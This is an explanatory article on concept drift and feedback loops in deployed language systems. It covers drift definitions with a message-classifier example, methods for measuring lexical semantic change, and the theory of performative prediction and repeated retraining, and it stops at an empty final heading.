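# Concept drift and feedback loops in deployed language systems

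## What concept drift is and how a language system can cause it

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a machine-learning model's inputs and the correct outputs. For example, when customers start using an old word for a new thing, a program that sorts their messages starts to get some of them wrong, even though the program hasn't changed. Computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1980s, mostly for models that predict a single quantity or category from a stream of data. Large language models, which generate the text in chatbots and coding assistants, can cause part of the drift that later affects them, because both people and later models learn from their output.

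### Inputs, right answers and the model

The usual description starts from a joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability that an input X arrives and that Y is the correct output for it. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each correct output for a given input. Input drift, which many engineers call covariate shift or data drift, is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X) stays the same.

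A model f returns an output f(x) for each input x, so its accuracy at time t is a sum over all possible inputs:

accuracy(t) = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(Y = fₜ(x) | x)

Accuracy can therefore move because different inputs arrive, because the right answers change, or because the model does.

Suppose a software company's classifier sends each customer message to one of three teams: billing, technical faults or staff conduct. In January, 60 of every 100 messages concern payments and 30 concern faults. The other ten read "My agent has stopped replying" and belong with staff conduct, because "agent" here means a human support worker.

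| Month | Payment messages sorted correctly | Fault messages sorted correctly | "Agent" messages sorted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 57 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 91% |
| June (new mix of topics) | 19 of 20 | 56 of 70 | 10 of 10 | 85% |
| December (new sense of "agent") | 19 of 20 | 56 of 70 | 2 of 10 | 77% |

By June a buggy release has filled the inbox with fault reports. The classifier is as accurate on each kind of message as it was in January (95%, 80% and 100%), but its overall accuracy drops by six points because more of the messages are now fault reports, which it has always classified least accurately. Input drift can just as easily raise overall accuracy without any improvement in the classifier. With 80 payment messages and 10 fault reports, the same classifier would score 94%.

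By December the company has launched an automated assistant that customers also call their "agent". In eight of the ten messages the sentence is now about a software fault, but the classifier still sends all ten to staff conduct. The probability that staff conduct is the right label for that sentence has fallen from 1 to 0.2, which is concept drift. The classifier loses another eight points even though the incoming text is identical to June's, so monitoring the text alone would not reveal the problem. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a change in P(X) can be detected without labels, while detecting a change in P(Y|X) typically requires labelled data. The repair also differs from June's. More examples of faults help in June because January's labelled examples are still correct, but by December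 the old "agent" examples teach the classifier the wrong label.

In label shift, the share of each correct answer, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. June's figures also fit this description, since billing fell from 60 messages to 20 and faults rose from 30 to 70. Label shift doesn't change P(Y|X) if each sentence can belong to only one team. But suppose that one customer in ten, with either kind of problem, writes just "It isn't working". In January, six of these messages are about payment problems and three are about faults, so billing is the best guess, with probability 2/3. In June the counts are two and seven, so the probability of billing falls to 2/9 and faults becomes the best guess, even though customers with each kind of problem write the same things as before.

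*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) notes that changes in class shares can alter P(Y|X). *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) classifies such changes, called label shift, as leaving P(Y|X) unchanged, but this is true only where the labels do not overlap. Concept drift can therefore occur without a change in word meaning. A new word sense also does not cause concept drift if the correct label stays the same, as it would have if the company had sent both kinds of "agent" complaint to one team.

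### Where the term comes from and how widely people use it

*Beyond incremental processing: Tracking concept drift* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) used the phrase "concept drift" before the literature of the 1990s made it common. In the paper's weather example, a low barometer sometimes precedes rain and sometimes does not, and good indicators of rain may become poor ones for months after a volcanic eruption. When a prediction fails, a learner must determine whether the failure is noise, meaning an exception to a rule that still holds, or the beginning of a new rule. The paper's program, STAGGER, counted confirming and contradicting cases for each rule and revised the rule when the pattern of errors changed.

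*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) added that rules change because the right answer depends on some circumstance hidden from the learner. For instance, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa, and a fashionable haircut meant something different to Beatles fans. The paper's algorithms relied only on a window of recent examples and stored old rules in case an earlier context returned.

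Whether a change counts as concept drift depends partly on which inputs designers give the model. If the message classifier also received the hidden context, the product each customer owns, December's change would be input drift. More owners of the automated assistant would be writing in, but the right answer for each combination of sentence and product would stay the same.

The term "concept drift" has a broad and a narrow sense. Gama and colleagues define it broadly as any change in P(X,Y), and call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) also counts both, as do Cerqueira and colleagues. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer point out in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) that others reserve "concept drift" for changes in P(Y|X) and call the rest "data drift". *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated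 software* (2026) uses this narrow sense. The narrow sense is more useful for language systems because a change in the mix of topics and a change in meaning need different evidence and different repairs.

Drift also varies in its timing. Drift is sudden when one rule replaces another at a single point, such as the day a company renames a product. It is gradual when old and new rules coexist for a while and cases of the new one become more frequent. New word senses would normally arrive this way, with "agent" meaning a person in one message and a program in the next. Some authors add incremental drift, in which a single rule changes continuously; Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor that slowly wears out. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as happens with fashions. A single odd message is an outlier and requires no adaptation.

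Sources disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change, so it treats summer heat, which comes every year, as part of the concept. Hinder and colleagues count seasonal change because they define drift as any statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. In practice, the difference again depends on hidden context, because a model can learn the seasonal pattern if it receives the date but will otherwise keep failing to predict the change.

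### The parts of a deployed language system

The table held the classifier fixed. In a working language system, f changes too, often without any training. The system's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers that training sets), the instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation (the system prompt), the documents that a search step adds to the request, any memory of earlier sessions, and the system's settings and tools. It also depends on the users, whose wording makes up most of the input. The weights change only when someone trains the model or replaces it. Everything else can change while the weights stay the same, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that such changes can alter a product's behaviour with no visible edit to the host application's code.

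In spring 2026, for example, users complained for six weeks that the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three unrelated product changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On March 26 engineers shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from idle sessions. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive, according to the postmortem quoted in Willison's (2026) *An update on recent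 Claude Code quality reports*. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make output less verbose, then removed it four days later after finding that it hurt code quality. Each change affected a different group of users on its own schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, and the company's internal tests did not at first reproduce it.

Memory alone can measurably change a model's reasoning. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) compared models' written reasoning with and without stored details about the user, on questions without checkable answers. Persona details shifted the reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model.

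Engineers also call all of this drift, usually "model drift" or "behavioural drift". It is a change in f rather than in P(X) or P(Y|X). A fall in accuracy doesn't show which of these changed, but giving the model the same inputs at different times can show whether f did. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4.1 judge an invented start-up in September 2025 and again a year later, using the same dated model name and byte-identical prompts for 5,400 calls each time. Both times, the model offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the second premium was about four fifths the size of the first.

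Facchini attributes this to "version drift", in which the provider changes the infrastructure, filters or default settings behind an unchanged model. That is an interpretation, because the 2025 run did not log which model answered. Facchini uses "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or withdraws a model. In October 2026, for instance, Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

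To tell whether a difference in a model's outputs between two dates reflects a change in the model, we need to know how much an unchanged model's outputs vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this variation between repeated runs "drift", although it is closer to what Schlimmer and Granger meant by noise. The variation is not negligible. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that they also measured how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%.

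*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple way to measure change in a whole system. The same set of requests is sent to two consecutive versions, and each outcome is classified by type, such as an answer, an abstention or a referral to a human. The statistic is the share of requests whose outcome type differs between the versions. A change of type may well be an improvement, and the statistic misses changes in an answer's content when the type stays the same.

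### When the system causes the drift

In the worked example, the classifier did not cause the new sense of "agent", which arose because the company launched a product and customers named it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this sort of drift exogenous, or external, and give the ageing of a hospital's patients as an example. Drift is endogenous, or self-caused, when it results from deploying the model; the literature also calls this "performative" drift. In their hospital cases, a triage model may cause input drift by altering which patients turn up. A model that predicts readmission may cause concept drift if it triggers follow-up visits that keep high-risk patients out of hospital, because the same patient records then go with a different outcome.

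A language classifier can cause concept drift through a simple routing rule. Suppose customers discover that messages containing "cancel" reach a human fastest. Customers who only need a fault fixed begin to write "I want to cancel", and the sentence stops being good evidence of a cancellation. The company retrains the classifier on the new messages, and customers adjust again. Theorists write D(θ) for the data that appear after a model with parameters θ is deployed, and they study whether this cycle of retraining and adjustment settles.

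This is a closed loop, in which the system's outputs affect the data it later receives or learns from. In an open loop, they do not. Machine-written text in the data is not enough to close the loop, as an experiment in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) shows. The experiment used models with 125 million and 760 million parameters that updated their weights after every chunk of text. In the closed loop, the current model wrote the text it would learn from next. In the comparison, the learner still trained on generated text, but a frozen copy of the starting model wrote all of it, so the learner had no influence over what that text would be. Freezing the writer removed 98.3% of the excess change in the smaller model and 98.8% in the larger, as measured on real text.

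A deployed language system can close the loop along four paths:

- Users learn which wordings get good results, and write to the system differently from the way they wrote before.
- Users' ratings of answers become rewards, scores that further training then pushes up.
- Text that the system wrote gets into the web pages and records from which developers assemble the next training set.
- People take up the model's vocabulary, phrasing and ideas, and carry them into speech and writing of their own.

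A language system can change its training data and its users' preferences at the same time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a process in which users pick the outputs they like, those outputs enter the next training set, and exposure to the model shifts what the users like. Earlier work had mostly treated users' preferences as fixed.

The main published classification sorts feedback loops into five kinds, according to which component the output affects. It comes from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), in which Pagan, Baumann and colleagues reviewed 24 papers. A sampling loop changes who uses the system. For example, if speech recognition fails for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and the remaining data come from native speakers. An individual loop changes the people themselves, for instance their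 opinions. A feature loop changes only what the system observes about them. An outcome loop changes the result the model was predicting, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower default. A model loop changes which examples reach the training set. The researchers also call a loop "adversarial" when people react strategically.

Under this scheme, customers who write "cancel" create an adversarial feature loop, since their wording changes but their problem does not. People who absorb a model's vocabulary create an individual loop. Ratings create a model loop, and so does model output that returns as training data. The category fits returning output loosely because the classification was developed from decisions such as loans and school admissions. A lender's decision determines which repayment records will exist, whereas a language model's output can itself be a training example.

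Loops also differ in direction. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change that started it, as when a forecast of a petrol shortage sends drivers out to fill their tanks and the pumps run dry. A loop can also be self-cancelling. For example, a traffic app that warns of a jam can divert enough drivers to clear the road. Both kinds distort how accurate the model appears. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts a patient's death. Doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, the patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct. A model that predicts hospital readmission will seem wrong if its warning leads to care that prevents the readmission.

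Pagan and colleagues warn that reinforcing loops do not always lead to runaway change and that self-cancelling loops are not always safe. A rush on petrol reinforces itself but ends once every tank is full, while a traffic warning that is too strong can move the jam back and forth between two roads day after day. A stable result can also be a bad one. In one of their simulations of a recommender with 1,000 users, anyone who gets no recommendation leaves, and newcomers join in proportion to the groups already present. One of two groups of about equal size shrinks from 504 members to 89 and stays near that level. In another simulation, by contrast, the recommender starts by underestimating one group's interest, but its recommendations keep producing new evidence of what those users like, and the error falls to about zero.

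## How word meanings change and how the change is measured

Lexical semantic change is a change in the senses a word has, or in how its uses divide among them. For example, the meaning of "agent" changed in the message classifier's inbox when customers began to use the word for a program. Linguists have studied such changes for more than a century, mostly one word at a time. Computational linguists now also measure them across large collections of text, which makes it possible to check whether the words in a system's input still mean what they meant in its training data.

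### Kinds of change

Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, give English examples of the main kinds:

| Kind of change | Word | Earlier sense | Later sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | queen | woman or wife | king's wife, female sovereign |
| Broadening | moon | the Earth's satellite | a satellite of any planet |
| Metaphor | grasp | hold | understand |
| Metonymy (a name passes to something closely associated) | board | table | the people around it, a governing body |
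| More negative | boor | peasant | ill-mannered person |
| More positive | nice | foolish | pleasant |

A word's meaning can change several times. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) lists "nice" as moving away from "refined" and "dainty" starting around 1890, so "foolish" and "pleasant" are two stages in a longer history.

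The usual explanation for changes in word meaning is that speakers stretch an old word to fit a new situation. Many of these situations come from technology. "Broadcast", for example, meant scattering seed until radio arrived. Others come from cultural change, social interaction and contact between languages. Some words change meaning without a new object to describe. "Wanting" used to mean "lacking" and now mostly expresses desire. Linguists call this subjectification because the word has come to express the speaker's own attitude.

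### One vector per word

The computational methods rest on the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar company. A researcher collects texts from two periods, turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers that summarises the company it keeps) and compares the vectors. Unlike an alarm on a live system, this procedure compares two finished collections. The usual measure is cosine distance:

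δ(x, y) = 1 − cos(angle between x and y)

It is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Hamilton and colleagues trained a separate set of vectors on each decade of text. The training adjusts a word's vector until it predicts the words that appear within four places on either side. Each training run can settle on its own axes, which makes vectors from different decades hard to compare. Suppose the 1900s vectors are (1, 0) for "happy" and (0, 1) for "seed", while the 1990s vectors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two words are at right angles in both decades, so their relation is the same. But the whole space has turned by 90 degrees, so "happy" is now at cosine distance 1 from its earlier vector.

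The remedy is to find the rotation R that brings one decade's vectors as close as possible to the next decade's:

R = the Q that minimises ‖Q·W(t) − W(t+1)‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

W(t) holds the vectors of all the words in decade t, and the condition on Q preserves the angles between them. Most words keep their meaning, so the best rotation brings most vectors close to their old positions. Words whose vectors remain far from their old positions may have changed meaning.

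Hamilton and colleagues tested this on 28 shifts documented by earlier scholarship. With word2vec vectors and a very large collection of English books, the method got the direction of every shift right, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. Finding changes without a list of known shifts was harder. Of the ten words that moved most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, seven had really changed. "Romance" was among the ten because some of the scanned books included advertisements.

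### One vector per use

Zichert and Simons (2026) point out in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* that a single vector works badly for words with many senses because it blends them all. Language models such as BERT instead compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. The same model can process text from both periods, so the vectors do not need to be aligned, but researchers must then compare two sets of vectors instead of two single vectors.

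Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, compare four ways of doing this, where A holds the earlier uses and B the later ones:

- Average pairwise distance takes the mean of δ(a, b) over every pair of an earlier and a later use.
- Prototype distance averages the vectors in each period and takes the distance between the two averages.
- Average minimum distance takes each use's distance to its nearest neighbour in the other period, averages these from A to B and from B to A, and then averages the two results.
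- Symmetric average minimum distance pairs the uses off one to one, closest first, and averages the distances within pairs.

In a toy version, a use of "agent" is represented as (1, 0) when it means a person and (0, 1) when it means a program. Two uses are at distance 0 if they share a sense and 1 if they don't.

| Case | Earlier uses | Later uses | Pairwise | Prototype | Minimum | Symmetric minimum |
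|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new sense arrives | 4 person | 2 person, 2 program | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Nothing changes | 2 person, 2 program | 2 person, 2 program | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shares reverse | 3 person, 1 program | 1 person, 3 program | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the new sense arrives, 8 of the 16 cross-period pairs combine a person use with a program use, so the average pairwise distance is 8/16, or 0.5. The later vectors average to (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from (1, 0), so the prototype distance is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The minimum distance is 0 from earlier to later uses, because every earlier use has an exact match among the later ones, and 0.5 from later to earlier, because half the later uses have no earlier match. This asymmetry is a sign that the word gained a sense rather than lost one.

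The other two cases show where the measures fail. Average pairwise distance is 0.50 both when a sense arrives and when nothing happens, because it also picks up the ordinary variety of a word with two senses. Average minimum distance misses the reversal completely, since both senses exist in both periods. (With real vectors, two uses of one sense never coincide exactly, so the zeros would be small positive numbers.)

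Goworek and Dubossarsky tested the four measures in seven languages by comparing each measure's ranking of words with a ranking based on human judgements. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With XL-LEXEME, an encoder trained to detect whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the pairwise and prototype measures scored 0.64. Symmetric minimum distance scored 0.69 after the researchers compressed each vector to a few dimensions. With general multilingual encoders, the pairwise and prototype measures scored about 0.35. The two minimum measures scored about 0.40, which rose to just over 0.52 after compression. The choice of encoder seems to affect the score more than the choice of measure does.

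### Sorting uses into senses

Another approach is to sort the uses into senses first and then compare the counts. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, illustrate this with "cell". Their early sample has 12 uses for a chamber, 18 in biology and none for a phone, and their later sample has 4, 11 and 18. If P and Q are the shares of each sense in the two periods and M is their average, the degree of change is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

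G = √( ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. G ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the distributions have no sense in common. For "cell", G is about 0.60.

People can sort a word's uses by sense, or a clustering algorithm can group the vectors of individual uses. A researcher can also give a language model a sentence and a list of definitions, perhaps with a few solved examples, and ask which definition applies. Counting the uses of each sense lets anyone see which sense grew.

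Counting the words grammatically linked to a word is also a transparent way to measure how its meaning changes. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) finds that "plane" lost adjectives like "horizontal" and "vertical" and gained ones like "military" as the aircraft sense took over. The method is less accurate than XL-LEXEME. Its best version averaged a correlation of 0.24 over four languages, against 0.58 for XL-LEXEME.

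### How well the methods work

Most of these scores come from SemEval-2020 Task 1, a competition on English, German, Latin and Swedish texts. The English texts date from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. For each of 156 target words, the organisers sampled up to 100 uses per period, and annotators rated pairs of uses from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses, keeping pairs rated 3 or 4 together and pairs rated 1 or 2 apart as far as possible. Because Latin has no native speakers, each Latin word had a single annotator, who compared its uses with dictionary definitions.

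The 33 teams had to say whether each word had gained or lost a sense, and to rank all the words by how much their meaning had changed (G). *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that won the yes-or-no task. The system gave each word one vector per period, used a linear map to align the periods, and measured change by cosine distance. Its accuracy averaged 68.7%, compared with 57.6% for answering "no change" every time. The best correlation in the ranking task was 0.53. Systems with a separate vector for each use of a word did worse, which surprised the organisers.

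The best English ranking score that a team documented in 2020, 0.44, is out of date. XL-LEXEME, from 2023, scores 0.76 on the same words. It scores 0.88 in German and 0.75 in Swedish, but it is no better than chance in Latin (−0.06). *Coupled Usage–Sense Processes* (Ezoe and Hisano, 2026) reports 0.75 for English and 0.82 for German on a related set of words, using a method that also locates when a change took place. The 95% interval for its English score runs from 0.54 to 0.88, so it is unclear whether the method beats plain average pairwise distance, which scored 0.71.

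Small word lists are one of the main complaints in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. With 37 English words, one answer moves accuracy by 2.7 points, and the margin of error can reach 16 points either way. The same formula gives a margin of about eight points for the average over all four languages, and the 2020 winner led a simple word-counting baseline by seven. (Comparing two systems word by word would be more precise, because they answered the same questions.)

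The critics also found errors in the texts. There were 212 scanning errors in 100 lines of the early Swedish data, and in the English data the software had recorded "without landing" as a use of the noun "land". Some of the official labels may be wrong too. German "Seminar" is labelled "unchanged", but the critics found strong evidence that its meaning had moved from a university department to the courses taught there. They also object that meaning often shifts gradually, so a list of separate senses imposes boundaries that the language lacks. These are good reasons to distrust small differences between systems. They aren't enough to explain the rise from 0.44 to 0.76 in English, though the uncertainty interval around either score would be wide.

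The competition also gave teams a prepared list of words, and searching a whole vocabulary is harder. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova, Lee and Kim in which many of the highest-scoring words had come to be used in different topics without changing meaning.

Slang is a harder test because its senses are rare and change quickly. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, labelled more than 12,000 uses of ten words that have both slang and standard senses, such as "salty" and "brownie". The texts come from 1980–1999, 2000–2009 and 2010–2020. GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples, chose the right sense for 77%, 80% and 83% of uses in the three periods. Its labels for whether senses were gained, lost or unchanged were right 76% to 87% of the time, depending on which periods were compared. Clustering was right 43% to 67% of the time.

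GPT-4o scored only 0.49 to 0.54 on macro-F1, which gives each sense equal weight however rare. Much of its accuracy therefore came from the more common senses. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures probably understate what prompting can do. The dataset also has a weakness, because its first two periods come from a historical corpus of American English and its third comes from Twitter. "Mammy" in the sense of "a large amount" appears only in the third period, but that may be because people write differently on Twitter.

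### Why a more frequent word has not necessarily changed

A word's frequency is its total number of uses relative to the size of the collection, whereas its meaning here depends on how those uses divide among senses. If the early counts for "cell" rose from 12 and 18 to 120 and 180 in a collection of the same size, the word would be ten times as frequent, but G would be exactly 0. Likewise, the rise of "delve" after chatbots became popular is not evidence that its meaning changed. Conversely, the two "cell" samples have similar totals (30 and 33) but divide very differently among senses.

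The competition included a baseline that scored each word only by how much its frequency had changed. Its correlation with the human ranking was −0.08. The organisers had deliberately matched changed words with stable ones of similar frequency history, so this result shows that frequency change could not predict meaning change for those words, but not that the two are unrelated in general. Even so, many systems gave higher change scores to rare words and to words whose frequency had changed, and for some systems the correlation with frequency exceeded 0.8.

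The likely reason is sampling noise. A vector built from 20 uses depends heavily on which sentences happened to be in the collection, far more than one built from 20,000. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes a check by Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman, who drew 30 samples of text, all from 1999. Word meanings should not differ between these samples, but the change scores were still significantly above zero. The three researchers also proved that for vectors built from word counts, the average distance between two samples shrinks as a word becomes more frequent.

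This casts doubt on one of the field's best-known findings. Hamilton and colleagues proposed that frequent words change meaning more slowly, but noise alone would produce the same pattern. They anticipated this problem and argued that they avoided it by starting each decade's vectors from the previous decade's. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) called the question open.

*Communicative need modulates competition in language change* (2020) tests whether word frequency biases a measure of similarity in meaning. The researchers copied a decade of text and, in the copy, relabelled some of a word's occurrences as a new word. The two words have the same meaning by construction, so if their measured similarity depends on how many occurrences were relabelled, the measure is responding to frequency.

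A rise in a word's frequency can still be a reason to look more closely, since a new sense brings new uses. But the evidence for a change in meaning has to come from the uses themselves. Even then, a change in the topics people write about can look like a change in meaning. "Male" appeared among the most changed words in one of Hamilton and colleagues' lists because writers had begun to discuss gender equality, although its meaning was the same.

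### When a change of meaning becomes concept drift

Whether a change of meaning causes concept drift depends on how much context the model receives, as it did for the message classifier. Ezoe and Hisano applied their method to about 100,000 US court opinions and found that "expectation" changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s. The word appeared in earlier passages about an expectation of payment and in later ones about a reasonable expectation of privacy, a test for unlawful searches that grew out of a 1967 Supreme Court case. For a program that files opinions by single keywords, this is concept drift, because "expectation" used to indicate a dispute about payment and now often indicates one about searches. The change is mostly input drift for a program that reads the whole phrase, because "expectation of privacy" is a new input and the right output for "expectation of payment" has not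 changed.

The SemEval annotations can be used to calculate how much accuracy a program loses when word meanings change, in the worst case where it sees only the word and not its context. A rule that always assigns a word its most common early sense would give a single sense to every use of German "Eintagsfliege", which means a mayfly or, figuratively, anything short-lived, and of Swedish "ledning", which can mean leadership or a wire.

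| Word | Rule correct, early period | Rule correct, later period | G | Gained or lost a sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eintagsfliege | 45 of 58 (78%) | 6 of 93 (6%) | 0.66 | No |
| ledning | 58 of 62 (94%) | 52 of 72 (72%) | 0.34 | Yes |

The rule fails far worse on "Eintagsfliege", which officially kept all its senses while the rarer of its two main ones became dominant. Anyone maintaining a language system should therefore track the shares of existing senses as well as the arrival of new ones. Average minimum distance missed this kind of shift between existing senses in the toy example.

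A language model can use the rest of the sentence, so it should lose much less than this rule. It is most vulnerable when the sentence is short or the sense was rare or absent in its training data. The mistakes in the slang study are consistent with this. In one tweet, the writer used "BMW" as a joking label for a person's ethnic background, and every model the researchers examined chose the car meaning.

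The slang texts stop in 2020, before GPT-4o's training ended, so these mistakes don't show how the model handles text written after its training. GPT-4o was most accurate on the most recent period, but the source also switched to Twitter in that period. None of the benchmarks above isolates how much accuracy a language model loses on text written after its training. Measuring that loss requires running one fixed model on labelled texts from before and after its training cutoff, with the same kind of source and mix of topics on both sides.

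## When retraining on self-influenced data settles and when it runs away

Companies usually deal with drift by retraining the model on recent data. If the drift is external, the new data reflect the change and the retrained model adapts to it. The outcome is harder to predict if the model helped to produce the data. For example, if the company retrains the model to handle the customers who write "cancel" to reach a human, those customers may change their wording in response, and the company would then have to retrain again.

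Theorists call this subject performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to philosophy's "performative utterance", a sentence such as "I promise" that performs an act instead of describing one. Economists were already asking in the 1950s how to forecast an outcome that the forecast itself affects. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turned the question into a mathematical framework for machine learning.

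### A model and the data it induces

Theorists call D(θ), which gives the data that appear under a model with parameters θ, the distribution map. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly that model does on an example z. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a fixed set of data. Here the quantity that matters is the loss on the data that the model itself induces:

risk(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ)

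θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the examples. Repeated retraining takes account only of the predictions. It gathers data under the current model and fits the best model for them:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ(t))

A stable point is a model that retraining on the data it induces leaves unchanged. It is the best model for that data, but another model might have a lower loss on the data that it would induce itself. The optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it induces.

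A loan example in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026), adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, shows the difference. Suppose that if forecasts had no influence, 70% of applicants with a good record and 30% of those with a bad record would repay. But for every ten percentage points a forecast is above or below 50%, the repayment rate shifts by two points in the same direction.

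If a lender forecasts that 70% of the good group will repay, 74% do. Retraining raises the forecast to 74% and the repayment rate to 74.8%, and further retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast and the rate agree. The average squared error is then 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% would produce a repayment rate of 76.7% and a lower error, 0.1833. That forecast is almost seven points too high, but it lowers the error by making repayment easier to predict. Minimizing the error also lowers the bad group's repayment rate, from 25% to 23.3%. "Optimal" therefore means only that the prediction error is as low as possible, which may not be good for the borrowers.

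Retraining generally cannot find the optimal model, because each round uses only the data that the current model induces. Optimality is also hard to verify. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether a model is stable takes only the data it induces, while checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other possible model, each evaluated on the data it would induce.

### When repeated retraining settles

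Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < μ/L

The three quantities are:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can change per unit of change in the model. The measure of change is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were soil.
- Strong convexity, μ, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. A loss with high curvature is like a steep-sided bowl, whose lowest point moves little when something tilts it.
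- Smoothness, L, is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or in the model.

If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most Lεd. When the average loss is bowl-shaped with curvature μ, a change of that size in the slope moves the minimum by at most εLd/μ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most ρ = εL/μ, and if ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

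How soon this happens depends heavily on ρ. The remaining distance falls below 1% of the original after 7 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9, and 459 if it is 0.99. In the loan example, each round leaves a fifth of the gap, so the forecast's distance from its final value shrinks from five points to one, then to 0.2.

Weak influence also keeps the stable point close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are at most 2Kε/μ apart, where K is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. That distance can still be large. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining settled far from the optimum, or never settled, under simple and realistic shifts.

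Retraining can fail to settle when any one of the assumptions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss has no curvature: θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ, and the loss is L·y·θ. If the current model is at 1, the outcome is slightly positive, so retraining moves the model to −1, where the loss is lowest. The outcome then becomes slightly negative, and retraining moves the model back to 1. The model alternates between these two values forever, however small ε is.

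Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose a writing assistant forecasts what share of readers will find a stock phrase overused, and drops the phrase if the forecast is a half or more. Every reader complains when the assistant uses the phrase everywhere, and nobody does when it drops the phrase. Retraining therefore moves a forecast of 0 to 1, then back to 0, and never settles because no stable point exists. Each of these forecasts has a squared error of 1, the largest possible, while a constant forecast of one half would have an error of 0.25. (The arithmetic is again from Perdomo and colleagues.)

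Such jumps occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Language systems also use thresholds when they route a message to one team, block a post or show only the top-ranked answer. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence "patently false in practice".

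### When the influence is strong or abrupt

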